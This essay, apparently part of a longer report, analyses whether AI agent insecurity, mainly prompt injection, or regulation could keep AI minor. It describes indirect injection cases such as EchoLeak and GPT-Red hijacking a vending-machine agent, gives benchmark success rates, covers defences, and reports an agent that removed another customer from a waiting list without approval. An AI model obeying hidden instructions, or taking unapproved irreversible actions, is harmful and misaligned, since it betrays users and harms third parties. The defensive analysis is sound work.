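A chatbot that can only reply can explain how to claim an airline refund, while an agent with access to the customer's email, browser and bank card can find the booking, fill in the form and follow up a week later. The agent saves much more time, but anyone who took control of it could read the email and spend the money. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) notes that models need browsers, connected apps and local files for real work, and that each of these gives outsiders another chance to influence them.

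Developers are quickly giving AI systems more access. In September 2026, OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests of the model behind them, each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, and follows up by email, text message and Slack.

Even so, "in proportion" is too strong. A model can prove a theorem, translate a contract or explain a medical term without access to anyone's accounts, and it can do a lot of programming on an isolated computer. But to avoid the footnote outcome, AI would probably have to save a lot of time on ordinary work, much of which consists of handling messages, records and payments. That would be much harder if nobody could trust AI with access to them.

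### How attackers take control of an agent

The main weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI system reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or a document, to make the system serve the attacker. Security researchers call this an indirect attack. They also use the term "prompt injection" for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules.

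Indirect attacks are the bigger problem for agents, because the victim doesn't have to make a mistake. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise her inbox. The agent has to read every message, including one from a stranger that contains instructions for AI agents. If the agent treats those instructions as part of its task, it may use the manager's permissions to send the stranger a confidential file.

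Researchers have shown that this works on real products. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. A single email could make the assistant leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

OpenAI has also trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models and find their weaknesses before criminals do. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test against the older model GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios,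 while human testers found one in 13 per cent. OpenAI ran these tests itself and had some interest in making GPT-Red look strong, but it had little interest in making its other products look weak, so the second premise seems sound.

### Why developers can't just patch the weakness

An ordinary software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, and the attack stops working once an engineer changes them and sends every user an update. The closest older equivalent to prompt injection is SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and badly written websites ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text from the form to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

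The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a fix like that. A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any documents as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing in the software forces the model to treat the parts differently. Developers train the model to prioritise their instructions over the user's, and both over anything in a document. The model usually does so, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

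The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works at Pillar Security. Fogel called the problem architectural and thought it could hamper the development of AI. He said that a model receives trusted instructions and material that an agent has looked up as a single sequence of tokens, with no reliable way to enforce a boundary between them.

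Drawing that boundary would be hard even with a different design, because users often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, as when they ask it to set up a printer using the attached manual. Whether the agent should follow a given instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user would want, and no simple rule gets that right every time.

Learned behaviour is also hard to correct. If a model treats a stranger's email as trustworthy, developers cannot fix this by editing a line of code, because no line of code produces the behaviour. They can only train the model on more examples, which adjusts a huge number of its parameters at once and may alter how it behaves elsewhere. Hoffman (2021) made an early version of this argument in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University.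 The paper appeared almost two years before ChatGPT and discussed machine-learning systems that defend computer networks. One of its examples was a model that identified a picture of a turtle correctly until researchers made tiny changes to the picture, which caused the model to classify it as a rifle.

Hoffman argued that such flaws "cannot simply be patched". Defences against one kind of deception had proved vulnerable to another, nobody had found a defence that worked against every attack, and perhaps nobody ever would. He was deliberately exploring a worst case and did not allow for new methods that might change this conclusion.

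His reasoning supports the third premise if that premise means nobody can guarantee a model will resist every attack. It doesn't show that attacks must keep succeeding often. People can't be patched either, and in an eight-month study of a large Californian health-care employer, more than half of the staff clicked on at least one simulated scam email. The important question for AI is how rare developers can make successful attacks, and they now publish figures on that.

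### What the robustness tests found

Robustness is the share of attacks that a model resists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the system card for the models that ChatGPT's paying and free users received in October. According to its results, as reported in 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* ("OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks"), Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, while Luna resisted 99.79 and 95.80 per cent. Sol therefore failed against about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect ones.

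OpenAI ran these tests itself and used the GPT-Red method both to train the models and to test them. A model trained this way may learn to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular, rather than attacks in general. One way to check is to see whether the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to the more robust GPT-6 Astra was as large when other people wrote the attacks.

Two outside sets of attacks make this possible. The security company Gray Swan tested both models for OpenAI on 1,810 attacks from its IPI Arena, where people compete to hijack agents. Another security company, PromptArmor, built the *FrontierBreach* benchmark from realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and added attacks based on ones its staff had discovered in real systems.

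| Test | Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks that succeeded on GPT-6 Astra | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own indirect attacks | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |
| PromptArmor | 33.3% | 7.6% | 4-fold |

The levels aren't comparable across the three tests, which count different things, but Astra was clearly harder to hijack in all of them. The gain was much larger on OpenAI's own test, which suggests that much of it was specific to GPT-Red's attacks. Customers probably got something closer to a threefold or fourfold improvement.

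PromptArmor tested 22 models in all, and its results varied widely. Attacks succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 91.4 per cent of the time against xAI's Grok 4.5. The average for the 21 models in the original test was 34.9 per cent. PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises how often its attacks succeed, so these rates may be higher than a typical company would see, though the ranking of the models should be more reliable. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists results from another benchmark, which also varied widely, from 10.7 to 29.6 per cent for five models in May.

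Newer models aren't always safer. The success rate of attacks on Grok fell from 91.4 per cent for version 4.5 to 33.3 per cent for version 4.7. But the rate for Moonshot's Kimi rose from 31.4 per cent for K3 to 50.0 per cent for K3.1 Pro, a difference well outside the margin of error. Robustness therefore seems to depend on how much work a developer puts into it. A company that picks a model mainly for its price could end up with one that attackers hijack several times as often as the best.

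The most encouraging result comes from OpenAI's test of dots. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. When no trial succeeds, a common rule puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials, or one in 5,500 here. A million agents that each received ten such attacks a year could still suffer up to 1,800 successful ones. The real limit is higher, because emails within one run aren't independent trials and a criminal might write better attacks. Human testers did find some weaknesses in dots. OpenAI says exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and that the attacks were often hard to reproduce.

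### When more training protects less

Developers mostly improve robustness by collecting successful attacks and training the model to resist them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment from November in which a larger collection of attacks gave worse protection. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack programs against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

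| | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks the program broke | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked, worst case | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The researchers think that once an attack program finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with different wording. The model then learns to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks but stays vulnerable to others. Hoffman feared something close to this in 2021. He expected that adapting to one attack would leave a system exposed to another, whereas here the problem was partly that the training attacks were too similar.

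A gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly luck, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. The test was also deliberately hard, since simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained model on all 40 tasks. Training therefore probably helped both copies, but the larger collection helped less. The experiment is no reason for developers to train on fewer attacks, but it does mean that the number of attacks a vendor has trained on is weak evidence of how safe the model is.

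The researchers also built a partial remedy, called PIPETTE. It rewards the attack program for finding new techniques, and it trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on a standard test, but attackers that kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 hard tasks. The agent still completed 65 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 62 per cent it completed before.

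### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A success rate of a few per cent looks much worse if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

GPT-6 Sol's failure rate on indirect attacks gives p = 2.87 per cent. The chance that 24 attempts are all unsuccessful is 0.9713^24, or just under 50 per cent, so the attacker has slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once.

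| Vendor's result | p | Attempts for even odds | Chance of success in 100 attempts | Chance of success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect | 2.87% | 24 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | 0.21% | 330 | 19% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct | 0.01% | 6,900 | 1% | 10% |

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so on these figures a patient attacker would eventually get through to almost any agent.

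However, real attempts aren't independent. In February 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached 79 per cent after eight, and 200 failures in a row would have been practically impossible. With safeguards, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent.

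The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. As an extreme example, suppose attacks on one task in 20 succeed 57.4 per cent of the time, and attacks on the rest never do. The average is still 2.87 per cent. But an attacker who picks a task at random has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, however many times they attack it, because 19 out of 20 tasks are safe.

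Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. GPT-Red succeeds so often partly because it adjusts each attempt based on the model's last response, so later attempts are better than earlier ones. All customers of a model share the same weights, so an attack that works on one company's agent may work on thousands of others on the same day. Hoffman noted that a deception that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. Cross reports that OpenAI's testers, working with simulated tools, found attacks that made an agent copy the hidden instructions into its emails and files, where other agents could read them.

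The expected number of successful attacks is the same whether or not the attacks are independent. If criminals send 10,000 attacks to different agents and the average success rate is 2.87 per cent, they should expect about 287 successes, though these may come in bunches. An insurer or a bank would care more about this number than about the odds for one attacker and one target. But the estimate depends on the 2.87 per cent rate, which comes from OpenAI's attacks and may be too high or too low for those that criminals send.

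### From a successful injection to real harm

An attacker who hijacks an agent gains only what the agent can do. The danger is especially great when an agent can see private data, reads material from strangers and can send information out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that summarises public news articles may obey a hidden instruction and produce a bad summary, but it has no private data to leak. Superalign also reports that in Anthropic's February tests, none of 200 attempts succeeded against an agent limited to programming with a few tools.

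A successful injection may still not lead to a loss. The agent may ask the user to approve a payment, monitoring software may block it, or the bank may reverse it. Suppose, for illustration, that 2.87 per cent of injections succeed, a quarter of the hijacked agents have the access the attacker needs, and a fifth of the harmful actions get past every check. Only about one attempt in 700 would then cause harm, and an attacker would need about 480 independent attempts, instead of 24, for an even chance of causing it.

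Nobody has good figures for the last two of those numbers, and multiplying them is probably too optimistic. The more work people hand over to agents, the more of those agents will have the access an attacker wants. Checks can also fail together. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the hijacked agent needed.

The size of the loss varies even more than its probability. GPT-Red's control of a vending machine put perhaps a few hundred dollars at risk, but the same control over a company's payroll could cost millions. If companies gave agents broad powers over money and records, even a low rate of successful attacks could cause large total losses. A company that kept those powers narrow might suffer little damage even if attacks succeeded much more often.

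## Whether insecurity would make people give AI up

Attackers can sometimes hijack AI agents, but that doesn't mean losses will outgrow the benefits, or that users would give the agents up if they did. Shops keep selling goods that people steal because they earn more from customers than they lose to thieves. A company can similarly weigh what it gains from an AI agent against what it loses to attacks.

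### When a company would keep an agent

In the simplest case, a company keeps using AI for a task as long as:

b > p × L

Here b is the benefit per task after paying for the model, p is the probability that an attacker compromises the agent during the task, and L is the loss if that happens.

Suppose an agent drafts replies to customers' emails and saves about $3 of an employee's time on each one. One email in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, and one such attack in 35 succeeds, the same rate as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Sol. That makes p one in 35,000. If a hijacked reply leaks a customer's details and costs $500 to fix, p × L is just over a cent per email. Attacks would have to become about 200 times as common before the company lost money.

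Now suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices and saves $10 of work on each. The value of p is the same, but an agent that can send any amount to any account might let an attacker steal $2 million. The expected loss is then $57 per invoice, nearly six times the benefit. The company shouldn't use the agent that way, but it has other choices:

| What the agent may do | Benefit per invoice | Expected loss | Net gain |
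|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay any amount to any account | $10 | $57.14 | –$47.14 |
| Pay known suppliers up to $5,000 | $8 | $0.14 | $7.86 |
| Prepare payments for an employee to approve | $6 | $2.86 | $3.14 |

In the third row, staff still handle the one invoice in five that falls outside the limits. In the last row, the employee takes six minutes to check and misses one fraud in 20. These numbers are illustrative, but the agent with a $5,000 limit would be worth having even if attacks were 50 times as common. Giving up AI is the best choice only if every version of the agent loses money, so a company that suffers losses will usually narrow the agent's access first.

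This condition is too strict because employees also pay fraudulent invoices, so the company should count only the losses beyond those it already had. It can also be too lenient, because a company may keep an agent that does more harm than good if a leak mostly hurts customers, at least until a court or regulator makes the company pay.

The value of p also depends on how companies use agents. As companies trust agents with more money, criminals will put more effort into attacking those agents. But attacks become less rewarding when companies limit agents' access to money, so companies are less likely to stop using agents altogether.

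### How companies can limit the damage

The $5,000 limit is an example of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of defences, lists least privilege among the principles that agent builders can borrow from ordinary software security. The limit works even if an attacker completely fools the model, because the payment system blocks any transfer above the limit. But somebody has to work out which permissions each task requires, and the agent gets stuck when they allow too few.

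Companies are therefore tempted to give agents too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and finances. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and approves payments that look legitimate in the company's records.

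Another defence is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted material, for example by using two models. The first receives only the user's request, such as "pay the plumber's bill in my inbox", and writes a fixed plan to find the email, read the amount and pay it. The second reads the email but can't use any tools, and returns only the amount. Hidden instructions in the email could still change the amount, but they couldn't add a step such as forwarding the inbox to a stranger. Other checks can track where each piece of data came from and block a payment to an account number that appeared only in the email.

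Security restrictions make agents less flexible. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends that once an agent has read untrusted material, the material should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. An agent that followed this rule strictly might be unable to set up a printer from its manual. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that separating material into compartments makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources, which is a large part of office work.

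Measurements of how much security reduces an agent's usefulness vary a lot. Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policy checks in CaMeL, a leading two-model design, halves its usefulness. Their own agent labels every piece of data with its source and always enforces the rules. On a set of banking tasks, it was about as useful as CaMeL without its checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a trusted program that inspects each action before the agent takes it. The program cut the success rate of attacks to 0.65 per cent and reduced usefulness by an average of 1.45 per cent.

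So strong protection doesn't have to make an agent useless. But both teams tested their own designs, and attackers who study a particular defence may do better. Adding defences doesn't always help either. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* warns that one defence can accidentally weaken another.

Human approval takes time. If an agent does eight hours of work but stops 20 times for a three-minute decision, the approvals use up an hour of the time saved. People who have approved hundreds of harmless actions may also stop reading the requests carefully. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring approval for actions that have a large effect or are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. They also want the people who design or run the system, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

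Insurance and liability rules determine who pays for attacks. They don't stop attacks, but they can encourage companies to be careful. At 1.5 times the expected loss, an insurer would charge about $86 per invoice to cover the unrestricted payment agent, but only 21 cents for the one with a $5,000 limit. Few companies would pay $86 to save $10, so most would accept the limit or go without insurance.

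### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American government's cybersecurity agency, joined the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK in publishing guidance on AI agents. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering simpler solutions first, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

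An incident later that year showed that agents can cause harm without an attacker. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review what the agents do.

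The agencies recommend starting with low-risk tasks and extending an agent's access and independence in stages, rather than giving AI up. But insecurity could make AI much less important even if hardly anyone stopped using it. If every organisation kept permanently to low-risk tasks, AI would do no sensitive work, such as handling payroll, contracts or medical records. Suppose AI with full access would add 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, and 60 per cent of that depended on sensitive work. Keeping to low-risk tasks for twenty years would leave a gain of 0.4 points a year, which lies between the two cut-offs for the footnote outcome.

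Such strict caution probably won't last that long, because the agencies link their advice to security practices, tests and standards that are still immature. Developers are also moving in the opposite direction. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, dots, four months after the guidance came out.

### Insecure technologies that lasted

Email has been insecure since its invention. Anyone can write to anyone, and the original design did nothing to stop senders from using a false name. Nearly half of all email is spam, and victims reported about $2.8 billion in losses from business email fraud to the FBI in 2024. People still send hundreds of billions of messages a day because email is useful and filters remove most of the spam.

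Payment cards survived fraud partly because of liability rules. Since 1970, American law has limited a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so most customers hardly have to think about fraud. Worldwide card fraud came to about $34 billion in 2023, or around 6.5 cents for every $100 spent. Merchants often pay fees of about $2 on the same $100, so the card industry can afford the losses.

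Around 2000, a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread through flaws in Microsoft's software. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls working at an investment bank when the SQL Slammer worm struck in January 2003. It scanned more than 90 per cent of the internet within ten minutes. The bank disconnected from the internet for a week while its staff fixed the flaw, at a cost of millions of dollars.

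Healey cites an estimate that the worms caused more than $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004, in 2025 dollars, or over $40 billion a year. Yet Windows continued to run on more than nine in ten personal computers, and businesses put up with the losses until a safer version arrived. Microsoft eventually stopped work on new Windows features for two months while 8,500 employees concentrated on security.

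Customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI about $108 billion a year and presumably think the products are worth at least that much, though some may be mistaken. Losses from hijacked AI systems would have to be more than twice the yearly cost of the worms just to equal that spending. There seems to be no reliable total for such losses yet.

Browser plug-ins are a better precedent for withdrawing a technology because it is insecure. Adobe Flash played video, animations and games on web pages, and Java applets were small programs that ran inside the browser. Both had repeated security flaws. In January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers. Browser makers gradually blocked both plug-ins, Oracle removed its Java plug-in in 2018, and Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020.

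By then, browsers could do most of what Flash did, more safely and without draining phone batteries as quickly. In 2014, 80 per cent of people using Google's Chrome browser on a computer visited a page with Flash every day, but by 2017 only 17 per cent did. People still watched videos and played games online, so security problems had helped to end Flash but not the activities people had used it for.

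If AI followed this pattern, a safer kind of agent would replace today's, which wouldn't make AI any less important. For some tasks, though, the safer substitute could be ordinary software. A fixed program can read invoices in a standard format without a language model, so nobody can hijack it with hidden instructions. AI would lose that work, but fixed programs are hard to write for jobs that vary as much as answering letters or researching a purchase.

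When a few companies control software, they can also withdraw it suddenly, as happened with plug-ins. Once browser makers had agreed to drop Flash, users had little choice. A few AI developers could similarly switch off an unsafe feature for millions of people, but they would have a strong commercial reason to bring it back in a safer form.

### When attackers use AI against all software

A company can avoid prompt injection by not using agents, but that doesn't protect its ordinary software from attackers who use AI.

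The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports how well OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute, part of the British government, designed the network without deliberately leaving a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, writes that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

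| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack on an earlier, easier network from the AI Security Institute, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts. The institute's chief executive said he had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer.

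Real attacks would be harder in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that OpenAI's safeguards were off. Criminals using the public version would have to get past those safeguards, but they may soon be able to use a model that anyone can download instead. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, such models were only about four months behind the best closed models, and their developers can't reliably enforce safeguards on other people's computers. That comparison came before the largest recent advances, so the lag could now be longer.

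Criminals are already using AI agents, though mostly for simpler attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers worked faster and more cheaply, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The centre thinks standard precautions could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. For now, the tools are also easy to detect because they make so many attempts.

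#### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Scholars disagree about whether AI will favor attackers or defenders in computer security. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI might affect each. Attackers need only one success and can choose when and whom to strike. But defenders design their own networks and can monitor them and prepare to recover. Lohn concluded that there was no single answer.

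Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks attackers can, for now, use AI more freely than defenders. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works. A defending agent has no such clear measure of success and works on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business as thoroughly as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each repair. Healey reports that attackers now first exploit a newly disclosed flaw after about three hours, while organisations take an average of 243 days to install the repair.

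In the longer run, the balance could move towards defence. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment on both sides may help attackers at first and defenders later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders independently find and repair a share d. Attackers can then use 100 × a × (1 − d) flaws:

| Share attackers find | Share defenders find and repair | Flaws attackers can use |
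|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

When both sides search more thoroughly, the number of usable flaws first rises and then falls, because attackers find few that defenders miss. The last row shows what happens if attackers adopt AI and defenders don't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest in defence. The model's assumption about how quickly defenders can repair the flaws they find is optimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that tools for finding flaws can help attackers too.

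A defender who gives up AI therefore stays exposed to attackers who keep it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Disconnecting from the internet would protect a company from many attacks, but few could stay offline for long, and even Healey's bank reconnected after a week.

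AI-driven attacks would more likely increase demand for AI than reduce it. Healey expects the main benefits of AI defence to go to organisations with large security budgets and to those that rely on the major AI companies for protection. Many hospital devices, home routers and industrial machines would remain exposed. That could be a very bad outcome, but AI would still matter if it had made much of the world's computing unsafe.

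### What could still make people withdraw

The argument would be much stronger if one attack caused a catastrophe, for example by shutting down a country's payments or electricity for weeks, and governments responded by banning agents. A ban would apply even to companies for which AI was still profitable, so whether they kept using agents would no longer depend on whether b > p × L.

Losses that nobody would insure could have a similar effect in some industries. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million to a hijacked agent in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely face more than 130, so it needs about $130 million available to pay them. But if all the companies use the same model, one new attack might hit all of them at once. If that happened once a century, the average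 annual cost would be the same, but the insurer would need $10 billion available.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI-related claims from their policies. If such exclusions became widespread, a hospital or bank might have to keep AI agents away from its important systems, even if most of its uses of AI were profitable.

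Governments can also help cover losses that insurers won't. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress committed the government to sharing the largest losses, and cover became widely available again. For uninsurable losses to keep AI minor until 2046, governments would have to withhold similar help, and insurers would have to refuse to cover even agents with narrow access, for most of the next 20 years.

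## Whether law or public opposition could stop AI

Governments and voters can hold back a technology that works well, so AI could fade even if models kept improving, investors kept funding it and nobody hijacked an agent. The main precedent is nuclear power. American reactors run about 90 per cent of the time, more than almost any other kind of power plant, but no company started building a new reactor in the United States between 1978 and 2013.

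### How nuclear power stalled

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Utilities began ordering large reactors in the 1960s and ordered about 40 in 1973 alone. That year the commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop.

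Utilities ordered only four reactors in 1975 and none in 1979. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and nearly half of the roughly 250 they ordered in total. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

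Reactor orders had already collapsed by March 1979, when a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released a little radiation, but the new safety requirements that followed the accident made unfinished plants more expensive. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was far worse and had more effect on European policy. In an Italian referendum the next year, 70 to 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and by 1990 Italy had shut all four of its reactors.

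AI Impacts mostly blames regulation for what happened in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules, sometimes when a plant was half built, so builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans. If a company borrows at 10 per cent and spends the money evenly during construction, interest adds roughly 30 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and roughly 90 per cent to the cost of one that takes twelve.

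Other research suggests that regulation was only part of the problem. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, attributes over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. Safety rules probably led to some of that supervision, so the two explanations overlap.

Falling demand growth explains the timing better. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis, but by only 2 to 3 per cent afterwards. A utility with ten power plants would need almost ten more within a decade at the old rate, but fewer than three at 2.5 per cent. Utilities cancelled coal plants in those years too. Most likely, weak demand ended the rush of orders, and high costs, partly due to regulation, kept orders from returning.

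France faced the same oil crisis and made the opposite choice. Pierre Messmer's government announced a huge reactor programme in 1974 without a parliamentary debate, and a single state-owned utility built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs. They now supply about 70 per cent of French electricity. But France's newest reactor, Flamanville 3, took 17 years to build and cost about four times the original estimate, so American regulators aren't the only reason reactors became expensive.

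China has about 60 reactors and is building around 30 more, with strong state support. Nuclear power still supplies only about 5 per cent of its electricity, because China has built other power plants even faster. A government can keep a technology small by opposing it, but its support doesn't guarantee that the technology will become important.

### Is nuclear power a footnote?

Nuclear power has changed the world less than the computer. It supplies about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, down from a peak of over 17 per cent in the 1990s. Even if it had succeeded much more, it would not have come close to the computer. AI Impacts estimates that under better regulation, replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity would save $16 billion a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of GDP, and IT added far more to output every year for decades. The greater loss is in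 health, since the same switch might prevent 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution.

The claim that historians give nuclear power a minor place is harder to support. A history of modern France could not leave it out, and it matters a good deal in accounts of climate policy. In most other countries, though, nuclear power comes close to the footnote outcome.

Countries could decline nuclear power fairly cheaply because coal plants supply the same electricity. The substitutes for AI are ordinary software and people's time. If AI becomes as useful as its developers expect, giving it up would cost much more than giving up nuclear power did, and the pressure to lift a ban would be stronger.

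### Other technologies that societies declined

AI Impacts has investigated three cases, including nuclear power, of what it calls a resisted technological temptation, where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The table uses figures from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
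|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Protests, political decisions and costly rules |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards were reluctant to approve them |

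These cases can't show how often societies resist a valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for examples of restraint by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then chose promising ones. A similar search for failed bans would probably also have found plenty.

The cases are more useful for showing how restraint works. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds that social norms are especially strong when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its reputation as well as a fine. Opponents also cite memorable disasters for decades. Regulators have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

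Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970. Once construction slowed, builders had fewer chances to learn, so costs stayed high and utilities had even less reason to order new reactors. AI developers also learn from their customers and use the revenue from them to pay for research.

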